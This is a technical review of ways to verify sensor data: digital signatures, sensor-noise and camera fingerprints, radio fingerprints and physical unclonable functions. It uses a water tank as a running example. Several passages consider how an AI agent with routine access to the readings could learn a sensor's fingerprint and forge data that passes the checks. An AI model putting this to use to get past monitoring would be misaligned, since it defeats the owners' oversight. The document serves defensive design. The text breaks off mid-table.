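A weakness in the mathematics would be worse, since a forger could then produce signatures without going near the sensor. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics chosen to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. They withheld their methods and named no algorithms, so the public doesn't know whether any signature schemes are affected.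 The test-ban stations' signatures, as Sandia described them in 2014, use elliptic curves. The post-quantum standards don't include that scheme, so the companies' reassurance about those standards doesn't cover it.

Sensors are awkward to update because they stay in service for so long. One of the detectors that Li, Vavrek and Peisert tested dates from 1985 or earlier and is older than the signature algorithm in the test-ban stations. Three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to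 change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them.

Newer signature schemes need the same caution. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers using one of the company's models found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. Shared-key codes like Sandia's original one are an alternative. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, rate them as faster than signatures and resistant to quantum computers. But they bring back the seismometer problem, because anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

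### What a fingerprint is meant to add

A physical fingerprint would tie the data to a particular object, whereas a signature ties it only to a key. A thief who copies the tank sensor's key does not get the noise of its ceramic, nor would a mathematical discovery that breaks the signature scheme reveal that noise. If someone inserts a false picture or water-level reading at the signing step, it may also lack the real sensor's noise. Arms-control researchers have pursued a related idea with a neutron sensor and a room monitored by radio waves.

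A fingerprint check can't replace a signature. Changing a single digit of a signed message makes the signature check fail. A fingerprint check is statistical, so the noise in a set of readings can look right even though somebody has altered the measured level. It also needs data detailed enough to contain the noise. A database that stores one rounded water level a minute may keep a valid signature but almost none of the sensor's noise.

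## Can a sensor be recognised by its own noise?

Researchers can usually pick one sensor out of a small group of the same model by its noise alone, and most published accuracies are above 90 per cent. But in most of these tests, a program chose among sensors that the researchers had already measured, and nobody tried to imitate a sensor.

### From noise to fingerprint

Two sensors of the same model have the same design, but their materials and assembly are not exactly the same. In an ultrasonic sensor, heat and small electrical changes in the ceramic make the voltage fluctuate. An electromagnetic flow meter measures the voltage that water produces as it moves through a magnetic field, so its noise depends on the size of the magnets and how precisely the electrodes are aligned.

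A verifier has to remove the signal before it can measure the noise. At the water tank, it can wait until the valve is closed and the pump is off, then subtract the constant water level from each reading. A program computes statistics of what remains over a window of a minute or two. One statistic is rarely enough to tell sensors apart. If one sensor's errors run +1, −1, +1, −1 millimetres and another's run +1, +1, −1, −1, both have the same average and spread, but the first alternates twice as fast. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can learn which combination of statistics belongs to which sensor. Alternatively, the verifier can measure how far the new statistics are from the enrolled ones and check whether that distance is within a set threshold.

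*NoiSense* tested the classifier on 44 sensors. Only 21 were in water plants, both research testbeds. The other 23 were cheap ultrasonic range finders on a bench, most of them pointed at a half-filled glass of water. The researchers took one reading a second, mostly cut the data into two-minute windows, and computed eight statistics per window, five from the readings and three from their frequency spectrum. The classifier only had to choose among sensors of the same type and model.

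| Type of sensor | Number | Correctly identified | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar level sensor | 2 | 99% | 50% |
| Flow meter, distribution testbed | 4 | 98.2% | 25% |
| Flow meter, treatment testbed | 4 | 96% | 25% |
| Cheap ultrasonic sensor, 5 volts | 15 | 97.65% | 7% |
| Cheap ultrasonic sensor, 3.3 volts | 5 | 97.36% | 20% |
| Pressure transmitter | 8 | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Industrial ultrasonic level sensor | 3 | 90% | 33% |
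| Cheap sonar range finder | 3 | 90% | 33% |

The paper's accuracy formula would inflate these results, because random guessing among 20 sensors would score about 90 per cent under it. The researchers probably didn't use it, since some of their results for 20 sensors are as low as 69 per cent. The table seems to give the share of correct answers instead.

The industrial ultrasonic sensors are the most similar to the one on the tank. They had one of the lowest scores but also one of the most realistic tests, in which the researchers trained the classifier on each sensor in its usual place and then moved the sensor to other tanks. An individual sensor can also score below its group's average. The classifier recognised one of the 20 cheap ultrasonic sensors only 86 per cent of the time. A verifier that checked such a sensor every two minutes would reject genuine data about 100 times a day.

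Another difficulty is that one of the eight statistics that helped to separate the sensors is the average error, which a verifier can compute only if it already has the true water level from another source.

### Which false readings NoiSense can catch

The researchers tested one kind of spoofing, in which they pointed a sensor at a wall and used a second device to send it a false echo. The classifier detected the attack with 99.28 to 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the group of sensors. However, it had learned from labelled recordings of the same attack, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect a forger with different equipment.

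The paper covers several other attacks with arguments instead of tests. A jammed or disconnected sensor gives a constant value with no noise, which should be easy to notice. Even that would improve on the treatment testbed, where cutting a sensor's wire raised no alarm by default. A forger who sends invented levels over the network should also get the noise wrong. But the researchers concede that *NoiSense* may miss a replay, or a forger who has learned the noise and adds it to false readings.

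They propose a challenge-and-response check that takes place in the water tank, whereas earlier designs such as PyCRA generate the challenge in digital electronics. A second ultrasonic device, perhaps on a buoy, listens for the sensor's pulse and sends back an echo. The echo keeps the level reading nearly correct, so the controller doesn't react, but changes its noise. The verifier switches the device on at a random time and checks that the noise in the stored data changes at that time. This should expose a replay. A forger who watches the live data could copy the change, but only after noticing it, which the researchers estimate would take around a minute.

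That estimate is the weak part of the argument, because a minute is roughly how much data their own classifier needs, and a better program might need less. They also report no separate experiment with the protocol.

### Choosing from a list and refusing a stranger

A classifier trained on 20 sensors labels every sensor as one of those 20. If somebody installs a twenty-first, the classifier may label it as the sensor that should be there. A verifier for a measurement channel needs to accept one sensor and reject all others, including devices that nobody has enrolled. A classifier's high accuracy at telling enrolled sensors apart doesn't show that it can do this.

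In *Physical Fingerprinting of Ultrasonic Sensors and Applications to Sensor Security*, Cheek, Khuttan and colleagues studied five ultrasonic sensors of the same model, with self-driving cars in mind. They put each sensor in a foam-lined box and recorded its pulses with a microphone. The strongest frequency varied from 40.36 to 41.03 kilohertz. Using the energy at 161 frequencies around this peak, they identified the sensor 95.4 to 99.7 per cent of the time at a fixed distance. When they mixed recordings from different distances, accuracy fell to 91.7 per cent. They call forgery infeasible but didn't attempt it, and they left the rejection of unknown sensors to future work. Their design can't detect a replaced sensor, because the check runs inside the sensor.

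A more demanding test comes from Lorenz, Thamsen and colleagues (2020), in *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication*. They wanted to protect the wire between a cheap temperature sensor and the device that encrypts its data. Instead of waiting for noise, they applied an alternating voltage to the sensor and measured its output, which depends on small differences in the circuit. Before deployment, the owner records the response at 1,000 frequencies. Later the device measures the response at *P* of them, and the verifier computes

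ε = √[(1/*P*) Σ (*x̂*ₚ − *x*ₚ)²],

where *x̂*ₚ is the enrolled response at one frequency and *x*ₚ the new one. It accepts the sensor if ε is below a threshold.

With ten frequencies, the check rejected the genuine sensor 2.9 per cent of the time on average and never accepted a sensor of a different model. The false acceptance rate for other units of the same model, none of which was built to imitate the enrolled sensor, varied widely by model. It was 0 per cent for one model, 1.7 per cent for another, 29.9 per cent for a third and 94.3 per cent for the last, whose response was almost flat over most of the frequencies.

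Lorenz and colleagues suggest allowing a second attempt after a rejection, which they calculate would cut false rejections to 0.084 per cent. That assumes the two failures are independent, but they suspect small temperature changes are the cause, and a sensor's temperature changes little between attempts made moments apart. A second attempt also gives a substitute another chance to be accepted. If its two attempts were independent, a false acceptance rate of 29.9 per cent would rise to about 51 per cent. The experiment used laboratory instruments and kept the temperature within about half a degree, so results in the field would probably be worse.

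The TUM Chair of Circuit Design in Munich makes the most modest claim. It works on fingerprints for Hall sensors, which measure magnetic fields and usually have no cryptography. Uneven material and slight asymmetries give each sensor a small offset voltage, and the researchers extract a fingerprint of "a few bits" from it. They say this helps against accidental or deliberate swapping and makes a sensor more work to fake. That seems about right, since three bits, for example, allow only eight fingerprints, so one substitute in eight would match by chance.

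Some newer proposals for industrial plants are bolder. *Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* (2025), a proof of concept, identifies sensor nodes by their electronic noise. Its security depends on the assumption that nobody can clone that noise. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) combines a fingerprint of the sensor's voltage with a physical unclonable function (PUF) and a time-based check.

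### The pattern in a camera's pixels

*NoiSense* took its idea from digital cameras, where noise fingerprints have been used for much longer. Police use these fingerprints to link photographs to cameras, and the fingerprints have served as evidence in court. A camera's sensor has millions of pixels, and each responds slightly too strongly or too weakly to light. This fixed pattern is called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU).

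To enrol a camera, an examiner takes several of its images, removes the noise from each with a filter, and subtracts the cleaned image from the original. If *I*ᵢ is the original and *W*ᵢ the noise that remains, the estimate of the fingerprint at each pixel is

*K* = Σ *W*ᵢ*I*ᵢ / Σ *I*ᵢ².

Suppose a pixel is one per cent too sensitive. It records 202 where it should record 200, and 101 where it should record 100. The formula gives (2 × 202 + 1 × 101) / (202² + 101²), or about 0.01. Real filters also leave traces of the scene and other noise, so the examiner needs several images.

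The examiner then slides the fingerprint across the noise of a questioned image and computes their correlation at each position. The usual score is the square of the highest correlation divided by the average squared correlation elsewhere. By convention, a score above 60 is a match. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) cites a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 at this threshold, with 97.6 per cent of genuine images detected.

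Phones and newer cameras have made that figure unreliable. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2020) compared images from different owners of the same model, using 372 smartphones and 114 cameras. Many models produced no false matches, but the false-match rate was 18.1 per cent for the Samsung Galaxy S10 at one resolution and 99.2 per cent for the Fujifilm X-T30, where serial numbers confirmed that the cameras were different. A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because false matches often scored well above typical genuine ones.

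The likely cause is software that processes the picture inside the camera and leaves the same pattern in every unit. Apple's portrait mode adds a pattern that correlates more strongly than the phone's own fingerprint. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) reports another that several Galaxy S models share. Better classifiers continue to appear, and *PRNU-Bench* (2025) reports an improvement of roughly 14 per cent, though this again measures how often the right camera ranks first in a list.

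AI-generated images can also falsely match a camera's fingerprint. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) compared 150 generated images with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. Every image from ChatGPT 5 matched every phone, as did 61 per cent of the comparisons with images from Adobe's Firefly Image 4. The cause was an anomaly in the corner of the generated images, and the false matches disappeared when the researchers used only the centre. The data set is small and the phones are old, but the results show that an agent that replaced a camera's picture with a generated one could have passed the standard check by accident.

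### Forging a camera's fingerprint

Forging a camera's fingerprint takes surprisingly little access. The forger in these studies has some photographs from the victim's camera, such as those on a public website, and wants to make a picture from elsewhere match that camera. In 2011, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen published a defence called the triangle test, which looks for traces that a forgery shares with the particular photographs the forger used. They concluded that planting a fingerprint without leaving a trace is much harder than people had thought.

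*Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2017) challenged that conclusion using 2,900 images from four real cameras. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) re-examined the original attack and defence in 100 simulated trials.

| Study | Images the forger had from the genuine camera | Forgeries accepted as that camera's | What the triangle test caught |
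|---|---|---|---|
| Geradts, simulated sensors | 10 | 100% | All forgeries, with 5% false alarms; 99%, with 1% |
| Li and colleagues, real cameras | 20 | 98–100% | 94–97% of the images the forger had used |
| Same study | 100 | 98–100% | 34–54% of those images |
| Same study | 300 | 98–100% | 3–7% of those images |

The two results for the triangle test aren't directly comparable, because Geradts counted forgeries and Li and colleagues counted the stolen images that the test identified. Identifying a few stolen images among hundreds can still expose a forgery. The test did better when Li and colleagues pooled the evidence from many images, but its average detection rate stayed below 88.3 per cent against a forger with 200 or more images. The table gives their acceptance rates for the stronger of two settings. At the weaker setting, acceptance fell to between 77 and 94 per cent.

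Geradts's 100 per cent figure is partly a result of the simulation's design, which adjusted each forgery until it reached the threshold. The more useful finding is that the alteration was invisible. He also found that a standard statistical cut-off for the triangle test would wrongly classify 13 per cent of innocent images as forgeries, so examiners have to set their own cut-off using comparable cameras.

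Neural networks can also learn to make forgeries, and Geradts knows of no equally explainable test for these. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to fool detectors that their system had never encountered. Their forgeries imitated a camera model, which is easier than imitating one particular camera.

### Who else can read the noise?

All of these forgers started from ordinary output of the genuine sensor. A noise fingerprint is present in the data, so every detailed reading gives a forger another sample of it. With a digital signature, by contrast, even a thousand signed messages shouldn't help anyone find the private key.

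*NoiSense* predicts that learning the noise of many sensors would take time and draw attention. That may be true of an intruder in a water plant, but the agent at the tank reads the level all day as part of its work, so its access would not look suspicious.

Storing only rounded levels would hide the noise from the agent, but also from the verifier. Some camera schemes instead give the verifier and the forger different data. The owner keeps the uncompressed pictures and publishes only compressed ones, which contain part of the fingerprint. This defence works only while the forger can't get the originals. At the tank, it would mean keeping the detailed readings somewhere the agent can't open.

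## Can a radio fingerprint be imitated?

Researchers have fooled programs that recognise radios by their fingerprints, and in one case the forger had no access to the program or its receiver. But most of the fooled programs had no way to reject an unknown radio. Programs that can reject unknown radios have seldom been tested against deliberate imitation.

An agent has less data to work from when forging an RF fingerprint than when forging sensor noise. The radio's imperfections are lost when the receiver turns the signal into a message, so the database doesn't record them. To collect samples, the agent would need access to a radio receiver within range of the tank.

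### What makes a radio recognisable

A radio transmits data by varying a steady wave, the carrier. Most digital transmitters build the signal from two components, called I and Q, that have the same frequency but are a quarter of a cycle apart. Changing the strength of each component changes the strength and timing of the combined wave, and the receiver recovers the data from those changes.

Small flaws in a transmitter's hardware distort its signal. The oscillator that generates the carrier runs slightly fast or slow, causing a carrier frequency offset. On a Bluetooth channel at 2.402 gigahertz, an error of ten parts per million shifts the signal by about 24 kilohertz. I/Q imbalance means that one of the signal's two components is a little too strong, or that the two are not exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. A DC offset is a small constant voltage on one of the components, which adds a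 steady trace of the carrier to the signal. The power amplifier is also nonlinear, and typically amplifies the strong parts of a signal slightly less than the weak parts. A receiver can normally recover the message despite these distortions.

The receiver never observes these flaws in isolation, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026). In simplified notation, the signal it works with is

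*y* = *R*(*h* ∗ *F*(*x*) + *n*),

where *x* is the ideal signal, *F* the distortion by the transmitter, *h* the effect of the air path, *n* the noise and *R* the distortion by the receiver. The symbol ∗ means that several delayed copies of the signal arrive together, because the wave also bounces off walls and other objects.

Only *F* belongs to the tank's sensor. Suppose the sensor's carrier is 20 kilohertz too high and the receiver's oscillator is 5 kilohertz too high. The receiver then measures an offset of 15 kilohertz. If the owner installs a receiver whose oscillator is 5 kilohertz too low, the measured offset becomes 25 kilohertz, although the sensor hasn't changed. This is one reason a fingerprint recorded with one receiver may fail with another.

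A single imperfection is rarely enough to identify a radio. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transmissions recorded from ships in the Istanbul Strait. The ships were broadcasting their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which cannot prove either. The paper estimates fourteen imperfections in each transmission, and only the carrier frequency offset separated the ships noticeably. Using that offset alone to tell enrolled ships from unknown ones gave an AUROC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network that learned from the raw I and Q signals reached 0.956 on the same task. Results like this are why most recent systems use such networks, but a network may also learn from the parts of *y* that have nothing to do with the transmitter.

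### The forger's own radio

The main argument for security is that a forger needs a radio too. If *s* is the signal the forger wants to send, the receiver gets

*y*′ = *R*(*h*′ ∗ *G*(*s*) + *n*′),

where *G* is the distortion by the forger's transmitter and *h*′ a different air path. If *s* is a recording, it also contains the flaws of the receiver that made it. The 2026 framework by Zhang and colleagues adds that these errors don't simply add up, since one part of the chain can amplify an error from another. An occasional match isn't enough either, because the forger has to stay within the verifier's threshold message after message.

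But the forged signal only has to look right to one receiver, not reproduce the sensor's circuits, and the verifier must already tolerate some variation in the genuine sensor's signal. The framework is also purely conceptual, so it explains why forgery should be difficult but doesn't measure how difficult it is.

Experiments with satellites give the argument some support. *Watch This Space* (2023) describes replaying satellite messages through a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio that transmits computer-generated signals. The detector separated replays from originals with an AUROC of 0.946. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it accepted 12 per cent of replays and rejected 12 per cent of genuine messages. The detector was meant to make attacks more expensive, a modest and probably realistic goal.

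*OrbID* (Solenthaler, Smailes and Strohmeier, 2025) did better against replay, with an AUROC of 0.98 for satellites of the Orbcomm network. But the same system scored only 0.53 at telling one Orbcomm satellite from another, so it had apparently learned to detect the replaying radio without being able to recognise the satellites. That helps against the one radio tested, which was connected by cable, but gives little assurance about a radio with fewer flaws.

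### Three attempts at imitation

Attacks on systems that identify individual radios are stronger tests of the argument. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used software-defined radios in a laboratory. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, worked entirely in simulation. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, attacked a system that recognises Bluetooth devices.

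| Study | Radios | What the attacker had | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* | Six real ones: four legitimate, one attacker, one receiver | Recordings of the legitimate radios from the enrolment period | 95.96% of replays accepted as some legitimate device |
| Xu and colleagues | Ten legitimate transmitters and one attacker, all simulated | A helper with a second receiver and full knowledge of the recognition program | Over 95% accepted as the chosen device in most conditions |
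| Albousayri and Hamdaoui | 31 real Bluetooth devices of one model | Its own radio and recordings of the target; no access to the victim's receiver or classifier | Without radio transmission, over 97% accepted as the chosen device among 12, and 39.6–50.3% among 31 |

The laboratory success rate of 95.96 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because the network had to classify every signal as one of the four legitimate radios. If any such match counts as a success, the rate should have been 100 per cent.

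A better measure of the danger is how consistently the network made the same mistake. In another test, the attacker's radio sent the same fixed message as the legitimate radios without imitating any of their fingerprints. The network labelled 98.06 per cent of these signals as device 4, whereas random guessing would have given each device a quarter of them. A verifier expecting device 4 would have accepted almost all of them. The network distinguished fingerprints so poorly that the attacker didn't need a good imitation.

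Xu and colleagues' simulation made forgery easier in several ways. I/Q imbalance was the only hardware flaw, so the attacker did not have to imitate oscillator or amplifier flaws, and the receiver had no flaws of its own. The helper also knew the classifier's structure and parameters. Even so, without a direct path between transmitter and receiver, the attack succeeded only 0.20 per cent of the time in one simulated office and 12.40 per cent in a simulated vehicle setting, though it succeeded 97.40 per cent of the time in another office. With a strong direct path, it succeeded at least 99.8 per cent of the time in all three.

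The simulated verifier used a fingerprint designed to stay the same whatever path the signal took through the air, so the helper could observe almost the same fingerprint from a different place. When both used raw signals instead, the attack did little better than guessing. A fingerprint that stays the same when the surroundings change is more useful to the tank's owner, but the simulation suggests that a forger may be able to study it from elsewhere.

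Albousayri and Hamdaoui's experiment is the most realistic of the three. Their attacker only listened to the target and had to pass as that particular device. Guessing would succeed about 8 per cent of the time among 12 devices and 3 per cent among 31. The success rates in the table come from feeding forged signals directly into the classifier, so the signals did not pass through the forger's transmitter or the air.

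The researchers then transmitted the forgeries through a cable, through the air from 1.5 and 7 metres away, and around a metal reflector that blocked the direct path. They give the success rates only in a graph, but report that success fell steadily as the signal weakened. Correcting for the flaws of the attacker's own radio improved success by up to 20 per cent and brought it close to the results without transmission.

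That improvement is the best evidence that a forger's radio doesn't always reveal the forgery. The attacker's radio added imperfections, but most were negligible and the researchers could largely correct the rest. The lower success rate among 31 devices is only partly reassuring, because classifiers of this kind also begin to confuse genuine devices as the number of devices grows. This classifier, too, had to choose an enrolled device, so the experiment doesn't show how many forgeries would get past a verifier that could reject a signal as matching none of them.

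### What the network learns besides the radio

Training rewards a network for identifying the right device, whichever part of the signal it uses. In the laboratory study, every signal reached the same receiver in the same indoor space, probably after reflecting off some of the same surfaces. In the fixed-message test, every device also sent identical data. The researchers concluded that the network had learned the surroundings and the message along with the transmitters, so an unknown device's signal from the same room resembled the signals in the training data.

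The evidence for an effect of the message is stronger than the evidence for an effect of the room. When the attacker's radio sent random data instead of the fixed message, the share of signals with the most common label fell from 98.06 to 48.03 per cent. The effect of the room is harder to establish because the researchers made all their recordings in one laboratory.

Ships' messages contain even more obvious clues, because a ship's position, course and speed can help to identify it. In Abdul Razak and colleagues' data, a program given only the decoded contents of part of each message, without the waveform or the ship's identity number, correctly identified which of 35 ships had sent it 60.6 per cent of the time. To test whether their radio fingerprint relied on such clues, the researchers trained it on the end of each message, which contains no position or movement data. It separated known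 from unknown ships with an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.891 when trained on an equally long stretch that included position and course. Most of its performance therefore did not depend on those contents. At the tank, the usual water level could become a similar clue, and a forged message reporting a false but ordinary level would then look more genuine.

One remedy is to reject a signal when the network is unsure which device sent it. The laboratory researchers tried this with a threshold of 95 per cent confidence, but most of the attacker's signals still got through. The threshold rejected 21.19 per cent of them with one type of message and 5.13 per cent with the other, though the paper's text and table disagree about which was which.

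The reason lies partly in how the network calculates confidence. It gives each enrolled device *k* a score *z*ₖ, and the softmax formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If the scores for four devices are 12, 8, 7 and 7, softmax gives the first device a confidence of 96.9 per cent. If every score is ten points lower, at 2, −2, −3 and −3, the confidence is still 96.9 per cent. Softmax compares the enrolled devices with one another, so the confidence can be high even when none of them fits the signal well.

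### Defences and the forgers they have faced

Some alternatives to softmax account for the overall level of the scores. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) uses an energy score, −log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). The energy score is about −12.03 for the first set of scores above and −2.03 for the second, so a threshold can separate them. The paper combines it with methods that limit unusually large values inside the network, which are common when the input is unfamiliar. On a public set of radio recordings, detectors tuned without any examples of unknown signals performed about as well as detectors tuned with them. This matters because the tank's owner cannot collect samples from every radio that might turn up.

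However, an unknown radio is not necessarily imitating a known one. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) reports detecting rogue devices better than standard neural networks, in a test with ten legitimate and five rogue devices that use LoRa, a long-range radio system for low-power equipment. *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* (2025) criticises earlier work for testing against only one of two threats, real rogue radios or computer-generated imitations, when an attacker might use both. One earlier detector was tested only on forgeries made by its own generator.

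Abdul Razak and colleagues improve the decision by adding up evidence over many messages. For each transmission, their program calculates *p*, the share of genuine transmissions that look even less like the enrolled fingerprints. It then updates a running total,

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + log(0.095/*p*ₜ)),

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. A typical genuine transmission with *p* = 0.5 lowers the total by 1.66, though never below zero. An odd one with *p* = 0.01 raises it by 2.25. At a threshold of 37, close to the average that the researchers used, 17 such transmissions in a row would trigger the alarm.

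The researchers tested this at least ten days after enrolment, on 31 ships that the system had never encountered. After they reset the threshold using recent genuine traffic, the system detected 88.8 per cent of the groups of 50 transmissions from unknown ships and wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of those from genuine ships. At that rate, a ship that reports every ten seconds would cause about nine false alarms a day, which is still a burden.

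The same system can catch an insider, meaning an enrolled ship that claims another enrolled ship's identity. Checking only whether the radio is on the list cannot detect this, and gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Comparing the signal with the claimed ship's fingerprint raised the AUROC to 0.991. If the tank's owner had a second tank with a sensor of the same model, the owner would need this comparison to stop one sensor from passing as the other. But the insiders in the test used their own unmodified radios. Abdul Razak and colleagues say they did not test forged or replayed fingerprints, or a forger who transmits while the genuine ship is also transmitting.

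Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested defensive choices against their own forgeries. Classifiers that used the phase derivative, the change in the wave's phase from one sample to the next, resisted the attack best and identified genuine devices most accurately. Raw signals were among the easiest to forge, which conflicts with Xu and colleagues' simulation. Albousayri and Hamdaoui's result deserves more weight because it comes from real Bluetooth devices. But it doesn't establish that the phase derivative is safe, because the attacker had prepared against a classifier that used raw signals. Hiding which part of the message the verifier examines helped less, reducing attack success by an average of between 8.5 and 13.7 per cent.

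Two papers propose several other defences but don't test them. In their 2026 framework, Zhang and colleagues recommend unpredictable test signals, challenge-and-response checks and timing checks, all of which should make replay harder. Xu and colleagues suggest training classifiers on forged signals, or having the transmitter add a disturbance that only the intended receiver can remove. The recognition software also needs protection. In *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that a publicly shared model can contain a hidden weakness that existing defences don't fully remove.

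### Checking phones in a shielded room

Fingerprinting is easier when the verifier controls everything except the transmitter. ScienceBlog's *Radio-Frequency Fingerprinting Detects Tampered Smartphones* describes a test bed that researchers at NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder built to check smartphones for tampering before users receive them. Each phone sits in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves, and an imitation base station makes the phone transmit a prescribed signal. In the formula, *x*, *h* and *R* are nearly the same for every phone, so the differences in *y* come mostly from *F*. A forger outside the chamber cannot replay a signal into the test.

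The researchers measured 12 phones, three each of four models, over 17 days. They identified the model correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, relying mainly on the small amount of energy that leaks into neighbouring frequencies. But one genuine phone gave unusual results because its half-empty battery increased the leakage.

The accuracy figure measures how well the system tells phone models apart, not how well it detects altered phones. The system cannot yet distinguish two phones of the same model, so it would not detect a swap between them. NIST's *Dataset for A Robust, Over-the-Air Test Bed for Radio-Frequency Fingerprinting* describes the work as part of a larger effort to build a database of genuine phones and detect counterfeits. A NIST follow-up, *Dataset for Radio-Frequency Fingerprinting Millimeter-Wave Commercial Off-the-Shelf Cellular User Equipment*, also deals with phone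 models rather than individual phones. In AIP Publishing's *Ensuring Smartphones Have Not Been Tampered With* (2026), the lead researcher, Améya Ramadurgakar, expects the method to serve military commanders and senior officials, whose phones would be checked before use. The tank's sensor, by contrast, has to be identified while it is working, through whatever air path the site provides.

### The sensor behind the transmitter

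An RF fingerprint identifies the transmitter, not the sensor that supplies its data. If someone alters the software in the tank sensor's processor, or replaces the ultrasonic sensor and leaves the radio in place, the genuine radio will transmit a false water level with a genuine fingerprint. Abdul Razak and colleagues build this limit into their assumptions. Their attacker controls everything in the message, and the only thing it can't control is the imperfections of its own transmitter.

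## How do physical unclonable functions work, and which have been broken?

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is usually a circuit on a chip whose responses are strings of ones and zeros. Researchers have learned to predict the responses of the best-known electronic PUFs that answer a verifier's challenges directly. One team also made a physical copy of a PUF built from memory cells, the type that chip makers have favoured. An AI agent is much more likely to have the data and computer needed to predict responses than the chip and laboratory needed to make a copy.

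### A key that exists only while the power is on

Most microcontrollers contain static random-access memory (SRAM), whose cells can serve as a PUF. Each cell consists of two small circuits that hold each other in one of two stable states, 0 or 1. When the power comes on, tiny mismatches between the transistors push the cell into one of these states before anything has written a value. Most cells settle into the same state every time, and the overall pattern differs from chip to chip.

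An SRAM PUF is a weak PUF, where "weak" means that it has very few challenges, not that it is insecure. In effect, its only challenge is being switched on, and its response stays inside the chip. The chip derives a secret key from the response and could use it, for example, to sign readings of the water level in the tank. Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar give the usual reasons for this design in *Security based on Physical Unclonability and Disorder*: no key sits in permanent memory while the chip is off, the manufacturer saves the cost of that memory, and tampering may destroy the key.

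A strong PUF has so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses, and the verifier checks those responses directly. At enrolment, the tank's owner would record the responses to a few thousand random challenges. The verifier would later send some of those challenges that it had not yet used and compare the new responses with the recorded ones. Anyone who holds a strong PUF can challenge it freely, so its security depends on the next response being unpredictable even to someone who has seen many others.

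Engineers judge both types by the distance between responses. If *r* and *r′* are two responses of *n* bits, the distance is the share of positions in which they differ:

*d*(*r*, *r′*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*r*ᵢ − *r′*ᵢ|.

Suppose the chip in the tank's sensor gives 10110010 on Monday and 10110110 on Tuesday. One bit in eight has changed, so the distance between repeated responses is 12.5 per cent. Another chip gives 00111001, which differs from Monday's response in four bits, so the distance between devices is 50 per cent. This is the ideal, because two unrelated random responses would differ in half their bits on average. A verifier sets its threshold between the two figures.

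### Repairing the response in public

A verifier can tolerate a few wrong bits from a strong PUF, but a key with one wrong bit is useless. Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar describe an array of SRAM-like cells in which more than 95 per cent of the bits were stable. The unstable bits could still cause several errors in a 128-bit key. The designer therefore stores helper data that lets the chip correct the errors.

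A simple scheme spreads each bit of the key over three cells. Suppose the cells start as 101 at enrolment and the key bit is 1. The chip writes the key bit three times, as 111, and marks the positions where the two strings differ, which gives the helper data, 010. A month later one cell has changed and the cells start as 100. The chip flips the marked position to get 110, and a majority vote restores the key bit, 1.

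The helper data can be public and stored outside the chip. Someone who reads 010 there learns that the middle cell differs from its neighbours, but not whether the cells started as 101, for a key bit of 1, or as 010, for a key bit of 0. The key bit stays hidden only if ones and zeros are equally likely. If the cells favour 1, 101 is the better guess, and the helper data reveals some information about the key.

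### Two signals in a race

The arbiter PUF, from 2001, was the first electronic PUF. Two electrical signals start together and race along parallel paths through a row of switches. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch, which sends the signals straight on if the bit is 0 and swaps their paths if it is 1. A small circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs 1 if the upper signal arrives first and 0 if the lower one does. Both paths have the same design, so the winner depends on tiny differences in delay that arise in manufacturing.

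With 64 switches there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges. Trying them all at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years. But the delays add up across the switches, so the responses are not independent.

Two switches are enough to show this. Suppose that after the first switch, the upper signal leads by 3 picoseconds if the signals go straight and trails by 5 (a lead of −5) if they swap. The second switch adds 1 picosecond to the lead if they go straight. If they swap, it reverses the sign of the lead and then adds 4.

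| Challenge | Final lead of the upper signal, in picoseconds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 |
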